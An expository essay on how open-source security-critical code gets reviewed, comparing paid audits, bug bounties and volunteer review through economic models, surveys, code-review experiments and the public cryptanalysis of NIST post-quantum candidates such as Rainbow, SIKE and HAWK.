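# Paid audits and volunteer review of open security-critical code

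## What it means for open code to be reviewed

Source code is the text that programmers write and that a computer turns into a running program. Open-source code is source code published under a licence that lets anyone read, use and change it. Much of the software that people depend on for their security is open-source, including the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers), the Firefox browser, and OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt traffic. Anyone can search such code for vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could use to break a program's security. The questions here are whether anyone checks the code unprompted and, where nobody does, how much checking money buys. The answers also bear on whether an AI company could publish its security design, meaning a description of how it protects its systems, and expect outside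 experts to examine it for free.

### Raymond's claim

Linus's Law is an optimistic view of how open code gets reviewed. The programmer Eric Raymond named it after Linus Torvalds, who built the Linux kernel in the 1990s with the help of strangers on the internet. Raymond had watched him do it, sometimes releasing more than one new version in a day. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Raymond argued that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and somebody will see how to fix it. People remember his shorter version, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which leaves out "almost" and the co-developers. Raymond's contributors used the software, learned how it worked and sent in corrections. He thought this self-selection was part of why the method succeeded.

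Raymond (2002) explained in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that a complex bug can cause different symptoms on different machines, and that each symptom gives a different trail back to the fault. Some trails are easier to follow than others, but nobody can tell which from the symptom alone. One expert trying them in turn may well start with a hard one, while a large group trying many at once will probably include someone on an easy one, even if the group is less skilled on average.

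If n people examine a piece of code independently, and each has a probability p of noticing a given flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, 300 readers have a 95% chance of finding the flaw and five readers have about 5%. But n is the number of people who actually examine the code, which can be two even for a program with a million users, and p is close to zero for a reader who does not know what a security flaw looks like.

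Linus's Law, applied to security, claims both that people may inspect the code and that competent people do inspect it for security flaws. Openness guarantees only the first, which is still useful. *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that users of open code can evaluate it themselves or hire one or more independent reviewers of their choice, so they need not rely on one party's verdict. Users have these options from the day any open program is released, even if no outsider has ever read its code.

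Whether competent people do look is an empirical question. Raymond's mechanism starts from a symptom, so it offers less assurance about vulnerabilities, which often cause no symptoms until somebody attacks, than about ordinary bugs. Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues (2021) write in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* that people browsing the web will not generally bump into a vulnerability in their browser. Somebody has to look for it, thinking as an attacker would. Torvalds had already told Raymond that of finding a problem and understanding it, "finding it is the bigger challenge". After Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that let attackers read secrets out of servers running OpenSSL, Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told Communications of the ACM that the adage was valid but that the key part was "enough eyes". He said visible code does not help if no one has the time or motivation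 to look at it.

Some statistical evidence supports putting reviewers' competence ahead of their number. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, analysed 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after adjusting for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. These are associations, and difficult or exposed code may draw more reviewers, so the study does not show that extra reviewers do harm, but it is evidence against using the number of reviewers as a proxy for safety.

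Raymond has defenders. Jeff Atwood agreed in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* that code only ten employees can see is unlikely to be reviewed as well as code open to the world, though he called Heartbleed a turning point for the law. Dirk Hohndel, then chief open source officer at VMware, said in eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* that the law still works, and that developers everywhere tend to put making things work ahead of making them secure. Both men were comparing open code with closed code, so their arguments don't show that a particular open program has had a competent security review.

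### From flaw to fix

A maintainer, paid or not, decides what goes into a software project and fixes its flaws. Raymond estimated that a typical project has a core of one to three such developers, surrounded by testers and occasional contributors who often number in the hundreds. However many people report flaws, that small core must triage the reports, which means deciding whether each flaw is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. The fix is a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and it protects only users who install it.

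A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, the catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability so that people in different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Software companies, open projects, researchers and others issue CVE numbers under common rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) count something as a vulnerability only if an attacker could exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means reading what should be secret, altering what should not change or stopping what should be running. To decide whether a report describes one vulnerability or several, issuers consider whether developers could fix each part independently. The rules leave much to the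 issuer's judgment.

Most published vulnerabilities also carry a severity rating, such as medium, high or critical, based on how much harm an attacker could do and how easily. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that Google's threat analysts, for example, call a flaw high-risk if exploiting it would have a notable, direct effect on the target's security and the attacker would face no major obstacle. Such a rating describes the flaw, not any one user's situation. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether their own systems expose it, and what a breach would cost them.

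Coordinated disclosure is the custom of reporting a flaw privately, giving the maintainers time to prepare a patch, and agreeing with them on a date to make the flaw public. The CVE Program lists such an embargo as a common element of disclosure policies but does not require one. Timing matters because publication also informs attackers. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent found early in 2026. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The problem is harder for open projects because anyone can read the patch and work out the flaw from it.

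### Four ways review gets done

Security review of open code comes about in four main ways, which differ in who pays and in what the payment is for.

| | Who pays | What the reviewer gets | What the project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer review** | Neither the code's owner nor an outside funder | Credit, a publication, practice, or safer software for an employer | Reports on whatever the reviewer chose to examine |
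| **Bug bounty**, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a valid vulnerability | The project or a sponsor | A reward per valid report, and nothing for a fruitless search | Valid reports, but no record of which code people searched in vain |
| **Commissioned audit**, a review of stated scope and length by hired specialists | The project, a user or an outside funder | A fee for the time, whatever turns up | A report of findings, tied to a stated scope |
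| **Continuous testing or scanning** | Usually a large company | Salaries for the staff who run it | A stream of findings for as long as the company pays |

A finding is one item in an audit or scan report, and it may not be a vulnerability. Much continuous testing is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find the ones that make it fail. More recently, companies have also used AI models to read the code.

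A bounty pays only for reported flaws, so when no reports come in, the project cannot tell whether the code is sound or nobody looked. An audit pays specialists to examine the code, whether or not they find flaws. Even if they find little, they report what they examined and for how long, which gives the project some evidence about that part of the code but none about the rest.

Volunteer review here means review that neither the code's owner nor an outside funder has paid for, though the reviewer may have a salary elsewhere. A university researcher who breaks an encryption library for a paper is a volunteer in this sense, and so is an engineer whose employer runs the software and wants it safe. The project pays neither of them and has no say in what they examine or when they stop.

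Alexopoulos and colleagues give the best picture of how paid and volunteer review mix in practice. They traced who had reported 4,756 CVEs in four large open projects up to January 2021: the Linux kernel, Mozilla's programs (chiefly Firefox), the Apache web server and the programming language PHP. They estimated the share due to bounties by counting CVEs with a confirmed reward as a lower bound and all CVEs from anyone who had ever received one as an upper bound. The range was 27–55% for Mozilla and 22–33% for PHP, while the share was about 6% for Apache and no more than 2% for Linux. The kernel attracted a steady supply of reports with almost no bounties. That is a success for unpaid review, but many of the reporters worked for companies, most notably Google, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and the Linux vendor Red Hat. The researchers could find no employer for the reporters of a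 comparatively large number of kernel CVEs, which may mean that these people were working in their own time. Mozilla relied more on its own organisation, which reported 33% of its CVEs.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that reporting was concentrated but open to newcomers. In Mozilla, 22% of reporters filed 78% of reports, while in both Mozilla and Linux roughly half of each year's reporters were new. Only 35% of the individual reporters had ever contributed code to any of the four projects. The researchers concluded that popularity alone does not bring a project enough people looking for vulnerabilities. However, the four projects are among the most prominent, and a study of people who filed reports cannot cover code that nobody examined.

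### Why a count of vulnerabilities is not a measure of safety

The number of known vulnerabilities in a project depends on both how many flaws the code has and how hard people have searched, so it can't alone show how secure the project is or how well a method of review works. Suppose one program has 100 vulnerabilities and its few reviewers find 10, while another has 20 and its many reviewers find 18. The second program has more known vulnerabilities, but only 2 remain for an attacker to discover, compared with 90 in the first.

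The figures for 2026 show the effect on a large scale. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November. A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 a day later, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase his company is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI. If he is right, most of the increase reflects harder searching, and many of the flaws were already in the code. Counts of serious flaws are affected too. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is good at finding vulnerabilities.

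The number of CVEs also depends on who assigns them. The Linux kernel's developers began numbering their own in 2024. Linux kernel documentation explains that almost any bug at that level of a system might be exploitable, so the team is deliberately overcautious and assigns a number to any bug fix it identifies as a possible security matter. In *Linux CVEs, more than you ever wanted to know*, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that the team went from issuing none to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025. Critics, some of them kernel developers, object that many of these entries mark no real vulnerability, and the team has withdrawn about a hundred, according to heise online's *Linux: Criticism, reasons and consequences of the CVE flood in the kernel*. Whether or not the critics are right, the kernel rose in the ranking because the numbering process changed.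 The search for bugs has since intensified too. TechSpot (2026) reports a rise from around 500 CVEs per kernel release to more than 1,500 in version 7.2, with AI tools catching most of the bugs in recent releases.

Counting only the flaws that attackers have used is closer to what users care about, but the counts are hard to interpret. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at a stable 1.4% or so, which would be about 1,400 vulnerabilities on its own total. That is about ten times Google's figure, so the two are evidently counting different things. Any such count also depends on how hard attackers try and how lucky defenders are in catching them.

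### What a fair comparison would need

To learn whether paid review finds more than unpaid review, a researcher would have to compare reviews of similar code, with effort that was similar or at least recorded. The code may differ because funders tend to pick important or worrying programs, while volunteers pick what interests them. Effort is hard to compare because an audit has a stated length, but volunteers rarely record their hours. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that any single measure can capture the effort spent hunting vulnerabilities.

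The researcher would also need a known set of flaws to score the reviewers against. One could plant flaws in the code, but these may be easier to spot than natural ones. An old version of the code whose flaws have since been found would also work, though it leaves out any flaws that everyone has missed. If neither option is available, two teams can review the code separately and compare their findings. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find than others, both teams tend to find the same easy ones, and the estimate is too low.

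No study appears to meet all three conditions. Alexopoulos and colleagues knew who reported each flaw, but not how long anyone searched or how many flaws remained. Meneely and colleagues had a list of flaws that reviewers had missed, but they studied a single project and did not compare paid reviewers with unpaid ones. Most of the other evidence comes from the histories of particular projects before and after they received funding, and the code, tools and people usually changed during that time too.

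## Why readable code can go unreviewed: incentives, surveys and experiments

Every user of a program may want it checked, yet have no reason to pay for the check. Economic models of this problem predict too little review when nobody coordinates the users, although one user with a lot at stake may review the code for everyone. Surveys and experiments also suggest that most programmers who read code are not looking for vulnerabilities and often miss those it contains.

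### Review as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is hard to withhold from anyone, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. The security of an open-source program is close to a public good because when a reviewer finds a vulnerability and the maintainers patch it, every user can install the patch, including those who contributed nothing.

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same open-source library, and an $80,000 audit would be worth $500 to each of them. Together they would gain $500,000, or $420,000 after paying for the audit. If they split the bill equally, each would pay $80. But a firm that paid the whole bill would lose $79,500, so none will do it alone. If 160 firms gave $500 each, they could cover the cost, but every firm would rather be one of the 840 that pay nothing. Somebody has to organise the payment, perhaps through a foundation that charges its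 members or a contract under which each firm pays only if enough others sign.

The example leaves out two reasons some code gets reviewed anyway. Reviewers may earn a reputation or a bounty, which they don't have to share with other users, and some users have far more than $500 at stake.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian models what happens when people have different stakes in whether a system works. Each person chooses an amount of effort x, which costs c per unit, and receives a value v if the system works. The person's expected payoff is P × v − c × x, where P is the probability that the system works. P rises with everyone's effort, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. Varian assumes that people choose their effort independently and care only about their own payoff, which excludes any pleasure or credit they might get from the work itself.

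If P depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest do none. Suppose a large bank joins the 1,000 firms. A secure library is worth $200,000 to the bank and $500 to each of the others. A week of expert review costs $8,000, and x weeks make the library secure with probability 1 − e^(−x/10). The bank will pay for nine weeks, because a tenth would bring it only about $7,700. None of the other firms will add a week, since even the first would be worth less than $50 to it, so the probability that the library is secure stays at 59%. If all the users acted together, they would buy 22 weeks and raise it to 89%.

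More users do not necessarily mean more review. When the work is equally burdensome and beneficial to everyone, Varian finds that total effort stays the same however many people join, while the ideal amount keeps rising. When the burden differs, a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work easily, so the system becomes more reliable as the group grows. This is a reasonable argument for a version of Linus's Law in which the crowd matters because it may contain one exceptional member. It fits the Linux kernel, where company employees report many of the vulnerabilities.

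Varian also considers systems that are only as reliable as the least effort anyone makes. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable such a system is, because any effort beyond that person's is wasted. Larger groups with varied costs are therefore less reliable. Modern software partly fits both cases. Reviewers' efforts add up within a single library, but a program may contain hundreds of libraries, and an attacker can look for the one that received the least care. A bank that pays for nine weeks of review on one library may still be exposed through another.

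The attacker's incentives make things worse. In Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower cost relative to what is at stake. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender must make as much effort as possible, and the attacker still keeps trying. With shared software, one flaw may let an attacker into all 1,000 firms, so the attacker's stake can be the total that could be stolen from them. Each firm weighs only its own loss when deciding how much to spend on defence.

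One remedy in the model is a fine, equal to the losses that failure causes other people, on whoever could prevent the failure most cheaply. That would give a company selling software the right incentive. But the person best placed to prevent failure in an open library is often an unpaid maintainer, who could respond to the threat of a fine by abandoning the project.

The economist Justin Johnson studied how open code gets written, not how reliable it is. Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, assumes that programmers are also users, and that each decides whether to work on an improvement that will then be free to all. An earlier version, Johnson (2001), *Economics of Open Source Software*, weighed the main attraction of open development, that it can draw on the skills of the entire internet, against the free riding that may follow when nobody can profit from the result. The model offers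 an explanation for why some useful programs never get written. It also implies that dividing a program into modules may or may not increase development, depending on whether the number of potential developers exceeds a critical size.

A security review is a harder case than the improvements Johnson had in mind. A programmer who needs a feature can see that it is missing and use it once it exists, but a program that nobody has reviewed looks the same as one that experts have examined thoroughly.

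### Waiting for somebody else

Users can't see whether anyone has reviewed a program, so they have to guess, and they may take its popularity as a sign that someone has. If a firm thinks there is a 90% chance that someone has already done an equivalent audit, the expected value of another one falls from $500 to $50. All 1,000 firms could reason this way even if nobody has done an audit. The mistake is easier to make with open code because so many people could have read it, and because volunteers who search and find nothing have little reason to say so.

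The same problem can arise even when a check is cheap enough for one firm to pay for by itself. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any firm can check the library for $200 of staff time, one check is enough, and the result is worth $500 to each firm. A firm should then check only if no other firm will. If the firms are identical and cannot coordinate, the symmetric solution is for each to check with some probability q.

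That probability must make a firm indifferent between its two options. Checking brings it $500 − $200 = $300 for certain. Waiting brings it $500 unless all the other n − 1 firms wait too, so

500 × [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)] = 300,

which means that (1 − q)^(n−1) = 0.4. The probability that all n firms wait is then 0.4^(n/(n−1)). It is 16% for two firms, 36% for ten and almost 40% for 1,000. Adding users makes it more likely that nobody checks, even though every one of them would gain by doing so alone.

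Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that organisations can make a system less reliable when they assign two or more people to an important task that any of them could do alone. The extra people are meant to make the system safer, but each counts on the others.

These models show that sensible people can leave important code unchecked, but not how often this happens. They may also underestimate how much review people do because they enjoy the work or feel a duty to do it. It therefore helps to ask the people who write open-source software.

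### What contributors said about security work

In 2020, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open projects, and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science surveyed contributors to free and open-source software (FOSS). They emailed contributors to some of the most widely used projects and also issued an open invitation, according to *FOSSコントリビューター調査レポート（2020年度版）* (Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues, 2020), the Japanese edition of the report, which is also available in English. They received 1,866 responses and analysed 1,196, of which 603 were complete. About 75% of respondents had full-time jobs, and just over half earned money for at least some of their open-source work. While 86% had formal training in software development, only 40% had any in developing secure software.

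The researchers asked people how they divided their open-source time among eight activities, such as writing new code, maintaining the project and reporting bugs. On average, responding to security issues took 2.27% of that time, and respondents wanted to raise this by only 0.06 percentage points.

These figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The Japanese translators note that the report's appendix gives 2.83% and 0.43 instead. Cloutier (2021), in *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation*, complained that he could not reproduce the headline figures from the survey data, that the report did not explain the calculation, and that the foundation had not answered his query after three weeks. His complaint was reasonable, but the choice between the two sets of figures makes little practical difference. For someone who spends ten hours a week on open source,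 the first set means about 14 minutes on security and a wish to spend some 20 seconds more, while the second means 17 minutes and a wish to spend less than three minutes more.

A more serious objection is that the category "responding to security issues" suggests dealing with a flaw after someone has reported it. A contributor who spent an afternoon searching for vulnerabilities might have put the time under bug reports, maintenance or "other". Respondents mentioned code review under "other", along with answering users' questions and managing the community, which together took about 5% of their time. The 2.27% therefore does not measure how much security review contributors do, and the survey's other figures are not enough to estimate it.

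The survey was also aimed at contributors. Most of the individual reporters whom Alexopoulos and colleagues traced had never contributed code to any of the projects they studied, so such a survey could easily miss many of these people.

The answers about attitudes are more useful than the time figures. Many respondents wrote that they did not want to spend more effort on security. One called it a soul-destroying chore best left to lawyers and people obsessed with procedure, and another found it unbearably dull. When asked what outside contributions would help most, respondents often named fixes for bugs and security flaws, free security audits, and easier ways to add security tools to a project's automatic tests. Nagle and colleagues concluded that developers generally want the results of an audit without having to become auditors.

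Nagle and colleagues doubted that paying existing contributors to concentrate on security would make a large difference, except perhaps in small projects that are short of people. They based this on how survey respondents ranked ten possible motives for their work. The three motives that appeared most often among people's top choices were needing a feature or fix, enjoying learning, and wanting creative work. Payment was the motive most often ranked in the bottom three, and it ranked low even among respondents who were earning money from open source. Nagle and colleagues recommended paying for outside audits and requiring the auditors to supply fixes that maintainers can add directly to the code.

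That advice seems sound, but the ranking is weak evidence that money does not matter. Most respondents already had a salary, as the researchers acknowledged, and a steady income makes it easier to rank pay below interesting work. The ranking also covered open-source work in general. Someone who writes new features for fun may still need to be paid for a tedious security review, and Nagle and colleagues suspected that unattractive tasks would need more funding than one might expect.

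The survey describes 2020, so its time figures should not be used for 2026. An undated Linux Foundation post, *Open source maintainers*, repeats the survey's finding that contributors had little interest in security work, and lists time to triage incoming issues among the things maintainers need. Since the survey, AI searches have greatly increased the number of flaws people report, so maintainers may well spend a larger share of their time responding. They would not necessarily do more searching themselves, and might do less if the reports take up the hours they would have spent on it.

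### What reviewers notice

Reluctance would matter less if programmers noticed vulnerabilities during ordinary work. Many open projects require a second developer to review each change before it is merged. Experiments have tested how well such reviewers spot vulnerabilities when they are not expecting any.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recruited 146 participants online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a short change to a Java program for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security, but they had hidden one of two vulnerabilities in the code, both caused by failing to check user input.

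One group's code contained an SQL injection flaw, a textbook example that many programmers learn to recognise. The program built a database command by pasting in the user's text, so an attacker could type something that the database would treat as part of the command. The other group's code accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws were visible in the code and easy to fix.

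The SQL injection was much easier to spot. Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) given code with the unchecked number. The researchers describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds, and the percentage who found it was about three times as high. Reviewers did better if they normally thought about vulnerabilities when writing code or if they reviewed code often.

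The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only seven of the remaining 52 found the unchecked number. Sixty people, or 41% of all participants, never found the flaw in about 140 lines of code. Some explained that they had been checking whether the code worked or was well written. Others looked at the flaw without knowing it was a vulnerability.

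The design could not fully isolate the effect of the warning, because participants who received it also got a second look at the code. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 new participants to different instructions before a single review. They reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, which contained two vulnerabilities. When the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

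| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Review it for security, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Review it for security, using a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems had a large effect. Checklists had no statistically significant further effect, even when the list was short and included items that pointed to the two flaws. Some participants said they had ignored the list or read it only after finishing. Others lacked the knowledge to apply it, including one who had thought MD5 was a good choice.

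The explanations from the first group resemble the free-rider models. Three people who missed the MD5 flaw said finding it was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. A reviewer in a real project may assume the same about code that gets none.

Money does not explain the difference between the groups, because every participant had the same incentive, a $5 donation to charity. The instruction to look for vulnerabilities made the difference. Volunteers can look for vulnerabilities without being paid, while a developer's salary doesn't ensure that he reads the code for that purpose. A commissioned audit adds some assurance that at least one person is looking for them.

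Even a reviewer who looks for security flaws may miss some. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which somebody would have to triage. Braz and colleagues take the study to show that manual review can be impractically expensive, because a piece of code may need several reviewers before one of them finds the flaw.

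Specialists may do better. Before the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues tried the code on two security engineers, and each found both vulnerabilities. Two people are far too few to estimate how often specialists would find them.

These percentages should not be applied directly to real projects. The programs were small and the flaws in the Braz experiments were deliberately simple, so reviewers of a large and complicated program might do worse. Braz and colleagues point out that people might also take more care over code they will have to maintain. In the 2022 experiment, only 165 of the 522 people who opened the study finished it, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious than the average reviewer. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more trustworthy than the rate in any one group.

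Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite two studies. In one, only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws. The other, which covered more than 3,000 open projects, concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Both can be true, because a review may prevent some vulnerabilities by improving the code generally, even if the reviewer rarely thinks about security.

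### What extra reviewers add

If one reviewer is likely to miss a flaw, a project can ask several. If n reviewers work independently and each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For five reviewers who each have a 30% chance, that is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

The formula also shows how much it matters whether reviewers are looking for security problems. In the 2022 experiment, 3% of reviewers with no security instruction found the password leak, against 46% of those who had one. At those rates, a project would need 99 reviewers without the instruction for a 95% chance of finding the leak, but only five with it. The 3% is one person out of 33, so the true number might be much lower or higher than 99, but the gap would probably still be wide.

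Real reviewers usually do worse than the formula predicts, because they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose half the flaws in a program are familiar types that each reviewer finds 60% of the time, and the other half are too obscure for anyone in the group to recognise. One reviewer will still find 30% of the flaws on average. Five will find almost all the familiar ones and none of the others, or 49% of the total instead of the formula's 83%, and even a hundred such reviewers could not find more than 50%.

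A less extreme difference between the two types of flaw still reduces the total found. If each reviewer finds half the flaws of one type and a tenth of the other, the average is again 30%, but five reviewers will find 69% of the total. The first reviewers find most of the easy flaws, and later ones spend much of their time finding them again. The 2021 experiment gives reason to expect this in practice, since two flaws with the same underlying cause had detection rates of 65% and 21%.

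Differences between the reviewers have the opposite effect. If one specialist has a 90% chance of finding a flaw and four other people have a 15% chance each, their average is 30%, but together they will find the flaw 95% of the time, mostly thanks to the specialist. A project therefore gains more from adding someone with unusual knowledge than from another person with the same training and habits as the rest.

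Adding reviewers can also lead everyone to put in less effort. Three careful reviewers who each have a 30% chance of finding a flaw will together find it 66% of the time. If two more join and all five relax, so that each one's chance falls to 15%, the figure drops to 56%. Cheng describes this effect, which a project would mistake for an improvement if it only counted its reviewers.

Even the 83% is less reassuring when a program has many flaws. If it has 20, and five fully independent reviewers together have an 83% chance of finding each one, they will miss three or four on average. They have about a 2.5% chance of finding all 20, and an attacker may need only one that they missed.

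## When outsiders review without being hired

Outsiders whom nobody hired have found some very serious flaws, including fatal ones in encryption methods that the US government was considering as standards. In Varian's model, these are cases where a large crowd contained an exceptional member. They are the best evidence for volunteer review, and their common features help explain why other published work may attract no volunteer reviewers.

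### Contests to break new encryption

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the US government's encryption standards, which software makers around the world also follow. In December 2016 it invited cryptographers to submit designs that would stay secure against quantum computers, which could break most of the digital signatures in use today. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST chose among them. NIST received 82 designs, accepted 69 and posted them online for public review. It cut the list to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. Two years later it picked four to standardise and kept another four under study. NIST's staff did their own analysis, but Alagic and colleagues write that the agency could not have chosen without the submitters and outside analysts.

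NIST does not hire those analysts. It publishes the designs and asks people to break them. Liu (2025) made such a request on NIST's public forum during a later contest, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. Academics respond because their careers depend on publications, and an attack on a likely standard makes a good paper. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that the best paper at Crypto 2026, a leading conference in the field, was such an attack. Many attackers also design their own candidates, so they have a professional interest in the weaknesses of rival designs.

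Outsiders report some attacks very quickly. NIST opened the first candidates to comment in December 2017. Messages forwarded by Alperin-Sheriff (2018) in *OFFICIAL COMMENT* show that two groups had separately reported attacks on a design called CFPKM by 2 January. In the later contest, Suhl (2023) announced in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* working code that could forge signatures for a candidate called EHTv3. The code needed 500,000 genuine signatures and about 122 hours on one processor core.

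Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, took much longer to break. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, and its secret key is a hidden structure that makes them easy to solve. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Beullens, 2022) recounts that researchers attacked Rainbow and its predecessors in the early 2000s, and that progress seemed to level off after 2008. Rainbow's entry in the NIST contest prompted new work. Other researchers improved two of the known attacks, and Rainbow's designers made the keys slightly larger. Beullens then found attacks that cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version by a factor of about a million, but the designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements.

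After Beullens's next attack, NIST dropped Rainbow, one of its three finalists for signatures. The attacker guesses a vector at random, which adds enough linear equations to make the problem much smaller. About one guess in 15 leads to a solution that exposes the secret key. Testing a guess took 3 hours and 32 minutes on a laptop, so the attack took about 53 hours on average against the smallest keys submitted to the second round. Beullens estimated that the enlarged keys would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop.

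SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, was broken that same summer, within weeks of NIST's decision to keep it under study. Each computer keeps secret a long path from one elliptic curve to another, but publishes the end of the path and some extra information about the path. Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, found that a theorem from 1997 lets an attacker use this extra information to check a guess about a short stretch at the start of the path. The check is a calculation that gives a recognisable result if the guess is right and almost never does otherwise. The attacker can therefore recover the path piece by piece. If a path had 100 steps with three options at each, trying whole paths could take 3^100 attempts, but checking each step separately would take at most 300.

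Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core, and the largest in just over three hours. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version. According to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), the original program did this in under five minutes. Castryck and Decru had public research grants, so it is unclear whether the prize influenced them.

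A funder commissioning an audit of SIKE in 2021 would have had no reason to look for someone who knew that theorem. NIST did not need to know whom to ask, because people with the right knowledge could volunteer, as Raymond's contributors did. Castryck and Decru learned just before publishing that two other researchers had begun to pursue related ideas, so the contest may have had more than one chance of finding the flaw, and I know of no audit that could guarantee that.

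But these successes were slow, and publication alone did not produce them. Cryptographers could read the design behind SIKE for 11 years before it was broken, and it survived three rounds of NIST's contest. Rainbow's case suggests that people looked harder once a design might become a standard. NIST can attract such attention to a few dozen designs at a time, but most software projects cannot attract it at all. A limited number of people can do this work, and some of the time they spend on a contest would otherwise have gone to other designs.

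### HAWK

HAWK, another signature scheme, was a candidate in NIST's later contest. It relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the nine designs that advanced on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation.

Volunteers had examined HAWK. In 2024 one group broke an assumption behind its security argument, and the designers amended it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, then showed that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could halve the scheme's security, measured in bits. Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, was thus helping to publish the conditions under which the scheme would fail. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted a separate claim about what happens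 when an attacker chooses the public key.

Volunteers also checked one another. In June 2026 four researchers published an attack they believed was far faster, but warned that they had not tested its assumptions. Saarinen spent two days trying to build it with AI models. The paper implied that doubling the problem size would raise the work roughly eightfold, but in his tests a number closely related to the work rose about 360-fold. One of the four, Cong Ling, later accepted that an assumption was wrong.

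On 28 July Anthropic released an attack that did work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a symmetry of the kind van Gent and Pulles had warned about. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea too early, and another found a way to use it. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at what Anthropic charges for using its models.

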